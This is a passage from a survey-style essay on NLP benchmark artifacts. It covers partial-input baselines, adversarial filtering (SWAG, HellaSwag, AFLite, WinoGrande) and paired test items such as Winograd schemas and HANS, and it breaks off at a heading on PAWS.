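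Eisenstein (2022) objects in *Informativeness and Invariance* that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose that *pizza* and *amazing* both correlate with praise in a set of reviews. In the review "pizza was amazing", replacing *pizza* with *movie* leaves the review positive, but replacing *amazing* with *greasy* doesn't. The correlation between *pizza* and praise comes from the reviewers' tastes and could reverse in another set, while the one between *amazing* and praise would fail only if the word changed its meaning or negation became much more common.

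Eisenstein also shows that the strict criterion is hard to meet. In his toy grammar, each review has a subject, a linking verb and an adjective. For no word to predict the sentiment, reviewers must like every food equally, and half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones must be negated, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". No natural collection of reviews meets these conditions. Even a balanced set can still contain words that change the label, since negating any sentence reverses its sentiment. He concludes that authors need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful, and should start with words that predict the label but don't affect it.

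Gardner and colleagues mention an exception to their rule. When a prepositional phrase could belong to either a verb or a noun, a phrase that begins with *of* almost never belongs to the verb *have*. This correlation reflects English grammar rather than a writer's habit.

Eisenstein's argument is more convincing for movie reviews, but the strict rule is easier to defend for analogy items. An option is right or wrong only in relation to the query, so no word in an option is evidence for the answer in the way that *amazing* is evidence of a positive review. If *finally* occurs mostly in wrong options, the most likely reason is how someone made those options.

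### Answering from the options alone

For multiple-choice tests, the obvious part to hide is the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues). The prompts included 5 to 25 solved examples, and the models received no further training. In 11 of 12 cases, the models did better than they would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so the models could probably recognize many of the right answers by their style.

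They then tested three explanations:

- **Memory of the test.** The models saw the question with four copies of the right answer, with blank options or with none, so that only a memorized letter could help. Accuracy stayed around the baseline.
- **Cues in single options.** The models judged each option separately as true or false. On ARC and MMLU they did worse than when they saw all four together, so they must have been comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models in this test did better with one option at a time.
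- **Guessing the question.** The models wrote a question to fit the options and then answered it. On ARC and MMLU this worked about as well as answering directly. The researchers read 50 of LLaMA-2's successes on ARC. In 43, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original.

The third result makes a benchmark harder to judge. A solver that works out the missing question and answers it is using the knowledge that the item tests, but its success also shows how predictable the item is.

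More recent models seem to do this often. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, ran 12 models on the options alone, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC. Letting the models reason before answering raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. In a sample of written reasoning on ARC, when a model guessed at the missing question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% if it chose a wrong one. The written reasoning passed three checks, but it may not reflect what a model actually does, and the researchers treat it as soft evidence.

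The researchers also show how reading a model's reasoning can help repair an item. One item asks which object best demonstrates an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. The repair moved the oddity to a wrong option instead of removing it, which is fine as long as the odd option is right in about a quarter of the items across the set.

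### Prompting finds less than training

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to choose answers without seeing the question. If a benchmark had no training items, they trained the model on half of the test set and measured its accuracy on the other half.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from options alone |
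|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |

On MMLU-Pro, the same model scored 23% with prompting alone. But testing only by prompting can be misleading, as results on GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, show. Models prompted with only the answer options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training they do better on GoldenSwag.

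MMLU-Pro has ten options per question where MMLU has four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but accuracy with the question hidden rose slightly. The second version of TruthfulQA has only two options per item, a change made after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out worked on the first version. A trained model still found 83% of the answers from the options alone.

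A solver is much less likely to find the right answer from the options alone if right and wrong answers are drawn from the same pool. In AnaloBench, a story that is the right answer to one query is a distractor for others, so a solver that sees only the options should score close to the chance rate of 25%. In ARN, hiding the query would measure how much the polished style of the near analogies helps a solver identify them.

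Chandak and colleagues prefer to drop the answer options. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it matches a reference answer. On hard problems from the MATH benchmark, this method agreed almost perfectly with rule-based grading (0.97, where 1 is perfect), while multiple choice agreed poorly (0.26). The method would be harder to use with story analogies, because very different stories can all be good analogues of the same one.

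### Training on the test set as an audit

Many benchmarks have no training items, and a separate training set might not share all the peculiarities of the test set. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest that designers audit the test set itself before release. The designers randomly divide the items into five groups and hide the essential part of each item. They then train a model on four groups and score it on the fifth. After five rounds, one for each group, every item has a score from a model that never trained on it. The average score estimates how much of the benchmark can be solved without the hidden part, and the individual scores show which items to check first.

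The benchmark questions are about pictures or videos, but the model, Qwen2-7B, received only the text. For multiple-choice items, the score is the average probability the model assigned to the correct option.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

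The change after training shows how much the model learned from the test set, as opposed to knowledge it already had. GPT-4o answers 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the picture, but Qwen learned almost nothing from training on MMMU, which suggests that GPT-4o's success comes from general knowledge. VSI-Bench and CV-Bench are built from templates, and their answers follow patterns. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

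Before training, the model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice items (25.5). Training added 5.4 points to the first score and 13.6 to the second, so prompting alone would have missed much of the difference between the two benchmarks.

Several VSI-Bench questions can be about the same room, so a model may learn about that room instead of a general pattern if those questions are split across groups. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in one group, a simpler classifier's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8, while the language model's gain hardly changed. Analogy benchmarks that reuse stories need the same precaution. ARN uses each pair of query and distractor in two items, so if the groups are random, a solver could learn from one item that a distractor is wrong and recognize it in the other.

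The audit took 36 minutes on one GPU for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions, so running time is no reason to skip it. On CV-Bench, the gain varied between runs from about 13 to 18 points. A small gain means only that this model found no pattern.

### Baselines that see only position

A baseline can also hide every word. McGovern and colleagues' benchmark NARB, which includes ARN as a ranking task, also has a task on rhetorical parallelism. It uses 80 Latin sermons by Augustine, in which an expert marked phrases with parallel form, such as "satiety might thirst" and "strength might be weakened". Given one phrase, the solver has to rank its parallels above other phrases.

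The measure is mean average precision. Each true match gets a score equal to the share of true matches among the candidates ranked at or above it. If a phrase has two matches and the solver ranks them first and third, their scores are 1/1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. The final score is the mean of these averages over all phrases, and a perfect score is 1.

| What the solver used | Mean average precision |
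|---|---|
| Cosine between embeddings | 0.889 |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.915 |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 0.928 |
| Distance between the phrases only | 0.984 |
| Embeddings and distance | 0.985 |

The distance solver used only the number of tokens between two phrases and which came first. It beat every method that used embeddings alone, because parallel phrases usually stand next to each other. McGovern and colleagues had taken the wrong candidates from the same sermon to keep the topic constant. This removed topic as a cue but left distance, since a random phrase from a sermon is usually far away.

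The 0.928 is hard to interpret for the same reason. The researchers computed the embeddings from the whole sermon, so neighboring phrases share context and their vectors may partly encode closeness. Adding embeddings to distance improved the score by only 0.0002, but there was hardly any room to improve. The test would be fairer if the wrong candidates were at the same distance as the right ones. The researchers did shuffle the candidates in the version with prompts to avoid spatial cues.

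Position also reveals answers in newer benchmarks, including some that ask a model to find the step where an AI agent's attempt at a task went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that replaying the run can confirm a decisive step in only 11.1% of the failures on one such benchmark, τ-bench. For the rest, the step is labeled by convention, usually as the point where the agent gave up. When most failures are labeled this way, a rule that always picks the last step is almost always right. On failures with a confirmed step, rules based on position perform near chance.

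### What a failed baseline can miss

A baseline at chance does not prove that the items are clean, because a cue can depend on both the visible and the hidden part. Feng and colleagues built a version of SNLI to demonstrate this. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and the combination gave the label:

| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
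|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so knowing only one code word doesn't help a solver predict the label. A model that sees both code words can memorize the nine combinations and answer every item correctly without reading the sentences.

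They found a milder case in the real SNLI. When they gave their hypothesis-only model the last noun of the premise, its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items it had previously failed. For example, the model changed its label for "The young boy is crying" to contradiction when it was given the noun *camera*. A person would consider that label a guess, but the model apparently relied on the training captions, in which children near cameras tend to be smiling.

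This limit matters especially for analogy items, where the most common cue is the similarity between query and option. A solver that sees only the options can't detect that cue. It could score exactly 25% on AnaloBench even if many items, like the one about the empty cup, can be solved by counting shared words. It would also miss ARN's reverse cue. Analogy benchmarks therefore need a second baseline that sees the query and the options but computes only a crude similarity between them.

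### What a successful baseline leaves open

A baseline above chance shows that a model could pass without the skill, but not that models given the whole item do so. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether such models ignore the premise. They mostly chose items that a hypothesis-only model had labeled correctly, kept the hypothesis, and edited the premise so that the label changed. In one item, the original premise has a girl walking an ox through a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. The edited premise has her riding the ox in the Sahara.

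A model that relied on the hypothesis would give the old label and be wrong. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI with all its cues, got between 76% and 90% right on five of the six kinds of label change. On the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it got 42% right. A bag-of-words model that saw both sentences got 16% right overall.

So the model did use the premise, as DIIN's score on the hard items had already suggested, but Srikanth and Rudinger's title still gives it too much credit. RoBERTa averaged 73% on the edited SNLI items and 91% on the original test set, though there were only 50 edited items of each kind. Some of that drop may come from the editing. But Srikanth and Rudinger also ran a parallel test in which the model judges whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. They edited the hypothesis, kept the new sentence, and attributed a small cluster of confident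 errors to strong cues in the new sentence. Their description of partial-input baselines as "agnostic warning signs" fits the evidence better than their title.

Researchers can test whether a model follows a particular cue by changing the cue while keeping the correct answer the same. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does this for models that judge where an agent went wrong in a run. It moves one cue within the run and leaves the error in place, so any change in the judge's answer must come from the cue. In an analogy item, researchers could use synonyms to replace the words that a distractor shares with the query, then check whether the model still chooses that distractor.

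## Filtering out items that models solve too easily

Once a partial-input baseline has exposed the items that a solver can answer without the intended skill, the obvious remedy is to remove or repair them. Adversarial filtering automates this. A model called the discriminator tries to solve the items, and a program drops or changes the ones it solves:

1. Split the items at random into a training part and a test part.
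2. Train the discriminator on the training part.
3. In the test part, drop the items that the discriminator solves, or replace the wrong answers that it easily rejects.
4. Make a new random split and repeat until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

Any pattern that the discriminator can learn from some items and apply to others counts against the items that have it, so nobody has to guess what the cue is.

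### SWAG and BERT

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to build 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each item gives the start of a caption and four possible endings. In one item, a woman on a stage sits down at a piano, and in the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

The right endings came from real captions. For each item, a small language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings, and the program kept nine at a time. The discriminator scored the endings using four simple models of style, which relied on features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. In each round, the program replaced two wrong endings that had scored below the right one with higher-scoring candidates. The discriminator's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

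Crowd workers then compared the real ending with five of the remaining wrong ones, and the researchers removed wrong endings that workers judged best or called gibberish. The best model they tested scored 59.2%, and a majority vote of five people scored 88%.

BERT reached 86.7% soon afterwards. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found out why in *HellaSwag* by training and testing BERT on damaged versions of the items.

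| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Caption and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings only | 74.8% |
| Endings only, with their words shuffled | 60.4% |

Even with no caption and the words in random order, BERT scored slightly higher than the best earlier model had with the caption and the original word order. It had mostly learned to distinguish human text from machine text, a difference that *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) had already identified as a possible confound.

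A stronger discriminator would not have fixed SWAG. When a large version of BERT filtered endings from SWAG's language model, BERT's accuracy settled at about 75%. With endings from GPT, which generates better text, it fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the candidates it receives, so it cannot remove a telltale style that they all share.

### HellaSwag and its re-examination

HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write endings and BERT-Large as the discriminator, and added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. After filtering alone, BERT scored 25.5% on the video items, but people scored only 60%, because some of the surviving machine endings were realistic. After several rounds in which workers flagged such endings and the researchers replaced them, people scored 94%. BERT's score on these items also rose, to about 52%, so human validation removed some of the difficulty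 that filtering had added. On the whole test set, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people 95.6%.

Zellers and colleagues looked for endings that people find ridiculous but that models failed to detect as such. This made the benchmark hard in 2019, but it became easy once models could detect ridiculous endings, because they could then reject them without reading the passage.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check all 10,042 items of the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with those of people. The paper reports implausible wrong endings in 85.1% of items, including one that contains the phrase "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". It also reports language errors in the wrong endings of 68.6% of items, but in only 24.1% of right endings. Part of that gap arises because each item has three wrong endings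 and only one right one. If every ending had an independent 24.1% chance of an error, 56% of items would have an error in at least one wrong ending.

Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, chose the right ending about 70% of the time without the passage and about 92% with it. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

Chizhov and colleagues put more weight on their finding that, on average, 68% of models' predictions stayed the same when the passage was removed. They conclude that the passage is not decisive for those items. This goes too far for a strong model, because two unrelated solvers with accuracies of 92% and 70% would both be right on 64% of items, and Qwen was right both with and without the passage on 67%. Qwen's 70% accuracy without the passage is better evidence against HellaSwag. Chizhov and colleagues do accept that the benchmark carries some useful signal when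 combined with others, because the right ending is nearly always the most plausible one.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

SWAG's method needs a model to write wrong answers, and using BERT as the discriminator means retraining it in every round. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) avoids both with AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering), which only removes items. Each WinoGrande item is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. In one, Robert wakes up at nine and Samuel at six, and the solver must decide which of them had less time to get ready for school.

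AFLite works as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa on a small part of the data, discard that part, and use the model once to compute an embedding of every remaining item.
2. Train 64 linear classifiers to predict the right option from the embedding, each on a different random set of 10,000 items.
3. Have each classifier answer the items it was not trained on.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these answers that are correct.
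5. Remove the items with the highest scores, up to 500 of them, provided they score at least 0.75.
6. Repeat with new classifiers until a round removes fewer than 500 items.

In this invented example, the cut-off is also 0.75, but a round can remove only two items.

| Item | Predictions | Correct | Score | After the first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | removed |
| B | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | removed |
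| C | 9 | 7 | 0.78 | kept, because two are already out |
| D | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | kept |
| E | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | kept |

If A, B and C share a cue, removing A and B leaves the next classifiers with fewer examples to learn it from. C's score may then fall to around 0.5, which would keep it in the benchmark. E's score of 0.25 is well below the 0.5 expected by chance with two options, so the cue in E probably points to the wrong answer. Keeping C helps to balance E.

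WinoGrande kept 12,282 of about 44,000 items. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the test items, and people scored 94.0%. When RoBERTa received only the blank and the words around it, it scored 50.0%, so associations between neighboring words no longer helped.

Some of the removed items look valid, though. In one, a monkey loves to play with balls but ignores blocks because he finds "them" exciting. Sakaguchi and colleagues count "exciting" as a cue because the positive word goes with the toy he likes. But a person would solve the item in much the same way, by knowing that animals play with things that excite them.

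The training results also suggest that AFLite removed items that taught the model something useful for the surviving ones, not just items with cues. RoBERTa scored at chance after training on the 9,248 filtered items, but 74.7% after training on 10,234 items from the unfiltered set. The two training sets were nearly the same size, and the test items were filtered in both cases. However, models can also fail to learn from a small set of very hard items for other reasons.

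### Items written or screened against live models

People can look for a model's weak points, which a filter limited to the items it is given cannot do. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced ANLI, a benchmark for which people wrote inference items while a model labeled them, with the aim of making it fail. The researchers trained a new model after each of three rounds. The writers worked against BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the other two.

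*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert questions in over a hundred subjects, used frontier models to screen questions. Several models attempted each question before its author could submit it, and the question went on to expert review only if they failed. For multiple choice, failing meant doing worse on average than random guessing. The organizers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this screening.

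A filter that removes the questions a model solves can leave faulty questions in the benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the question stays in. For example, if 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key and the model never gives the keyed answer to any of them, all 20 stay in.

| Sound questions the model solves | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Faulty share |
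|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 980 | 20 | 2% |
| 80% | 196 | 20 | 9% |
| 95% | 49 | 20 | 29% |

A stronger filter raises the share of remaining items that contain errors, even though it introduces none. Review therefore has to come after screening, as it did for Humanity's Last Exam.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used 18 different models as AFLite filters on the evaluation sets of four benchmarks. For the two inference benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI, they had labels from five crowd workers for every item. The stronger the filter, the less the workers agreed on the items that survived. Low agreement can mean that an item is mislabeled, ambiguous or simply difficult, and the researchers could not tell which.

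People also do worse on filtered items. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied AFLite to SNLI, using RoBERTa's embeddings.

| Solver | Original SNLI | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 77.8% |

After AFLite filtering, RoBERTa went from 4.5 points above people to 15 points below them. Training on less data explains little of this, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. But human accuracy also fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that AFLite may remove items that are easy for good reasons. They suggest that future filters take human performance into account.

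The main defense of filtering is that models trained on filtered data do better on tests collected separately. One such test, HANS, contains sentence pairs that share many words although neither entails the other. On its three kinds of non-entailment, training on filtered SNLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 88% to 94%, from 28% to 46% and from 22% to 39%. On other tests, accuracy changed little, rising on some and falling on others. The HANS results are good evidence that filtering weakens the word-overlap cue in training data, but only indirect evidence about the filtered test set, which could still lack valid items or contain too many errors.

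### Cues created by filtering

Removing every item that a cue solves lets a solver use the cue to rule out the label it once predicted, as Gururangan and colleagues warned about the word *no*. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain *no*, of which 60 are contradictions, 20 are neutral and 20 are entailments. If a filter drops all 60 contradictions, a solver that sees *no* and guesses between the other two labels will be right half the time instead of a third. If the filter drops only 40 contradictions, 20 items remain with each label, and the word no longer helps predict the label.

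Embedding similarity is the obvious filter for analogy items, but removing every item it solves would recreate ARN's reverse cue. If the right answer is the more similar option in 700 of a hypothetical benchmark's 1,000 two-option items, dropping all 700 leaves a test on which always choosing the less similar option scores 100%. Dropping only 400 of them leaves 300 items of each kind, so always choosing the more similar option and always choosing the less similar one both score 50%, which is chance.

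If a solver fails on u items with m options each, the designer should keep u/(m − 1) of the items it solves. With 300 failures and four options, that is 100 items, so the solver scores 25%, which is chance. With more than two options, the designer should also test the rule of choosing the least similar option, because it could still score above chance.

AFLite's small steps make overshooting less likely, because new classifiers stop solving items once the cue has weakened. Le Bras and colleagues also tried using a single model to remove the most predictable items all at once. RoBERTa scored 72.1% on what remained, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure, so repeated filtering removed more of the cues. But the hypothesis-only score of 48.5% is well above the third expected from guessing among three balanced labels.

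The version Phang and colleagues used did not limit how many evaluation items a round could remove, and most filters removed more than half in the first round. The weakest models tended to score slightly higher with stronger filters. One explanation the researchers offer is that weak filters leave behind items on which simple rules give the wrong answer, so models that use those rules do worse than chance.

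AFLite also needs more items than most analogy benchmarks have. On WinoGrande, it trained each classifier on 10,000 items and discarded nearly three quarters of the dataset. AnaloBench and ARN are far too small for that, so balancing a few measured cues is more realistic.

### Fairness between models

Phang and colleagues ranked 18 models before filtering, then again after filtering with each model in turn. Apart from the weakest models, which were already at the bottom of the ranking, nearly every model dropped several places on the set it had filtered, and none rose. In ANLI's second and third rounds, RoBERTa scored clearly below chance while most other models were at chance.

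BERT-Large came first on HellaSwag even though it was the model used to filter the items. This seems to be only weak evidence that filtering doesn't handicap the filter model, because the other models were considerably weaker to begin with, and a handicap could easily have left the order unchanged.

The rankings of the other models also changed from filter to filter. With the strongest filter, no model scored above 45% on MultiNLI, where most had scored between 80% and 90%. When scores are that close to chance and to each other, a few items can change the order, so some of the changes in ranking are due to noise rather than unfairness.

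Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, point out that a filtered benchmark rewards models for being different from the filter model, whether or not they are better. Suppose the filter model solves 900 of 1,000 items and a new model solves 800, with unrelated errors. If the benchmark keeps only the 100 items that the filter model failed, the filter model scores 0% and the new model scores about 80%, so the new model looks much better even though it did worse on the full set.

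They also argue that models' failures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. Filtering can remove every item that tests a skill the filter model already has, so a later model without that skill would not score lower. Classifying the remaining items by skill can show what the benchmark still tests. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) classified the items in ANLI's development sets by hand, according to the kinds of inference they involve, in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*.

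Bowman and Dahl acknowledge that harder benchmarks still have a statistical advantage. A few thousand items are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. They suggest keeping an ordinary benchmark for regular use and adding occasional contests in which people try to defeat several systems.

Using several models as filters would spread the handicap among them. Phang and colleagues suggest this but did not test it, and they note that it would cost more and would not fix the low agreement that appeared with every filter. Adding filters also isn't enough if they all look for the same simple features of style, as SWAG's four discriminators did. The easiest precaution is to leave the filter model and related models out of the ranking, or at least to mark their scores. *FrontierScience* (2026) discarded some tasks that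 OpenAI's internal models solved, and it warns readers to expect a bias against those models.

### Where the filtered benchmarks stand

| Benchmark | Best model at release | Later model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59.2% | 86.7% (BERT) | 88% |
| HellaSwag | 47.3% | about 92% (Qwen 2.5, 32B) | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 79.1% | 91.2% (UNICORN) | 94.0% |

Even the later models in the table are old, so these three benchmarks have little room left to separate the strongest current models. HellaSwag still appears in reports on new open models, such as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3. UNICORN's WinoGrande score comes from *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), which says it was achieved despite little progress in commonsense reasoning. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing a few examples.

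Zellers and colleagues expected models to solve HellaSwag eventually and proposed using better models to build a new version each time. This keeps the test hard, but scores on different versions can't be compared, and each version retains the flaws that its own filter misses.

In 2021, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance on ANLI's last two rounds. No model in that comparison had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Humanity's Last Exam has already been partly replaced. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, lists the full exam as a legacy evaluation and a set called HLE-Diamond as part of the company's main index.

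## Paired items and questions that share no words with the answer

A filter removes whatever cue its model detects. When designers already know the cue, they can write the items so that it can't help. For lexical overlap, they can either keep the words the same while changing the answer, or make sure the question shares no words with the passage that answers it.

Word overlap predicts entailment in SNLI because of how its writers composed hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailments and 0.2% of the other pairs. If the three labels are equally common, answering "entailment" for every such pair is right 8.8 / (8.8 + 0.2 + 0.2), or 96%, of the time. The rule applies to only about 3% of the hypotheses, so it adds little to a score. But it is almost always right when it applies, so training does little to teach a model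 the exceptions.

### Winograd schemas

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentence pairs. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it is too large", *it* means the trophy. If *small* replaces *large*, *it* means the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and the solver has to pick the noun that the pronoun refers to.

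Any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both items in a pair, so it gets exactly one of them right. For example, always choosing the noun closest to the pronoun scores 50%. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a history of the test by several of the people who built it, gives this as the main advantage of pairs.

A surface rule can still solve both sentences in a pair if it uses the word that changes between them. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", *fast* tends to occur with racecars, and *slow*, which replaces it in the twin sentence, tends to occur with buses. A program that only tracks which words occur together gets both right. Levesque's conditions ruled out such pairs, but according to the history, this condition is hard to check because the answer depends on which texts one counts the words in. Writing the pairs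 was also slow. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and he and his colleagues rejected several because they could find no natural wording.

For *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, crowd workers looked for sentences that word association could solve. They flagged 37 of the 273 in the standard collection. In one, Sam has broken his ankles and walks with crutches, and in a month or so "they" should be unnecessary. Word association is enough to tell that "they" means the crutches, because *unnecessary* suits crutches much better than ankles.

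In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used two partial-input baselines to look for less obvious associations. One deleted the two nouns, leaving "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The other kept only the part with the pronoun, "because it is too large". In both cases, the model had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. The researchers tested a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande and also counted the pairs in which it got both twins right.

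| What RoBERTa received | Sentences right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Sentence without the two nouns | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 25% |

If the model without the nouns could solve some pairs and chose at random on the rest, it could solve about a fifth of them. When Elazar and colleagues removed the sentences that crowd workers had flagged, the model still got 34.4% of the pairs right, so the workers had missed some of the associations. Success doesn't always indicate association, though. Both baselines solved the trophy pair, which is so famous that RoBERTa may have memorized it.

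Elazar and colleagues conclude that much of the claimed progress on Winograd schemas is unjustified, but association plays a smaller role in their results than this conclusion suggests. Given whole sentences, RoBERTa got 79.4% of all pairs right, and 79.1% after the flagged sentences were removed, so those sentences did little to raise its score.

RoBERTa solved 108 of the 136 pairs and 244 of the 272 sentences, so it got exactly one sentence right in each of the other 28 pairs. In those pairs it must have chosen the same noun both times, even though the word that decides the answer had changed. Scoring by pair gives a model no credit for this, whereas scoring each sentence separately gives it half.

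Another way to make a pair is to swap the two candidates and leave the rest of the sentence alone. This works when, for example, both are people's names. A solver that follows the sentence should change its answer to match. According to *Exploring Unsupervised Pretraining and Sentence Structure Modelling for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019), 131 of the standard items allow such a swap. The study counts an item as consistently solved only if the model is right both before and after the swap. The swap catches a model biased toward one name or position, but it would catch a model that relies on word association only if that model also has such a bias.

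In a 2016 competition, no system did much better than chance on Winograd schemas. By November 2019, a model had reached 90.1% on the standard collection. "The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge" concludes that solving the schemas does not show a general ability to reason with common sense. Pairing had removed the cues that both twins share, but models could still learn much about trophies and suitcases from text.

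### HANS and its three heuristics

Winograd schemas prevent many cues from working, even if the writer hasn't identified them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) instead started with three specific rules that they expected natural language inference models to learn, and wrote items on which each rule fails. Their test, HANS, is the one on which filtered training data had helped RoBERTa.

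A model that follows the lexical overlap heuristic predicts that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. The subsequence heuristic limits this to hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise, and the constituent heuristic limits it further to runs that form a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause. In MultiNLI, the models' training corpus, far more examples support each heuristic than contradict it.

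| Heuristic | Premise | Hypothesis it wrongly accepts | Training items for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 and 261 |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 1,274 and 72 |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 1,004 and 58 |

Even the 261 items that contradict the overlap heuristic are weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can learn to answer "contradiction" in those cases and otherwise keep using the heuristic.

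A program generated the 30,000 items in HANS from 30 templates. Half are true entailments, so the heuristics give the right answer on them. McCoy and colleagues chose a vocabulary in which any of the people could plausibly do any of the actions. Otherwise, a solver could reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without reading the premise.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, where guessing scores 50%, it did as follows:

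| Heuristic | Entailment, where the heuristic is right | No entailment, where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

The model's average over the six cells is 55%, which looks like guessing, but the separate scores show that it answered "entailment" almost every time. It got none of the non-entailments right when the two sentences differed only by swapping subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

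Crowd workers found HANS difficult too. McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions, and the rest averaged 76%. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the remaining crowd workers did about equally well on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%), so their errors, unlike BERT's, don't seem to come from the heuristics.

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items made from the same templates to the training data, and BERT scored 100% in all six cells. To test whether it had only learned the templates, they retrained it with some left out. BERT learned to reject sentences with subject and object exchanged without seeing any in training. But when the valid passives were left out, BERT rejected every one of them, including "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors". It had accepted all of these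 before the extra training. The remaining passives in the training data were all non-entailments, so BERT had apparently replaced one shortcut with another.

### PAWS

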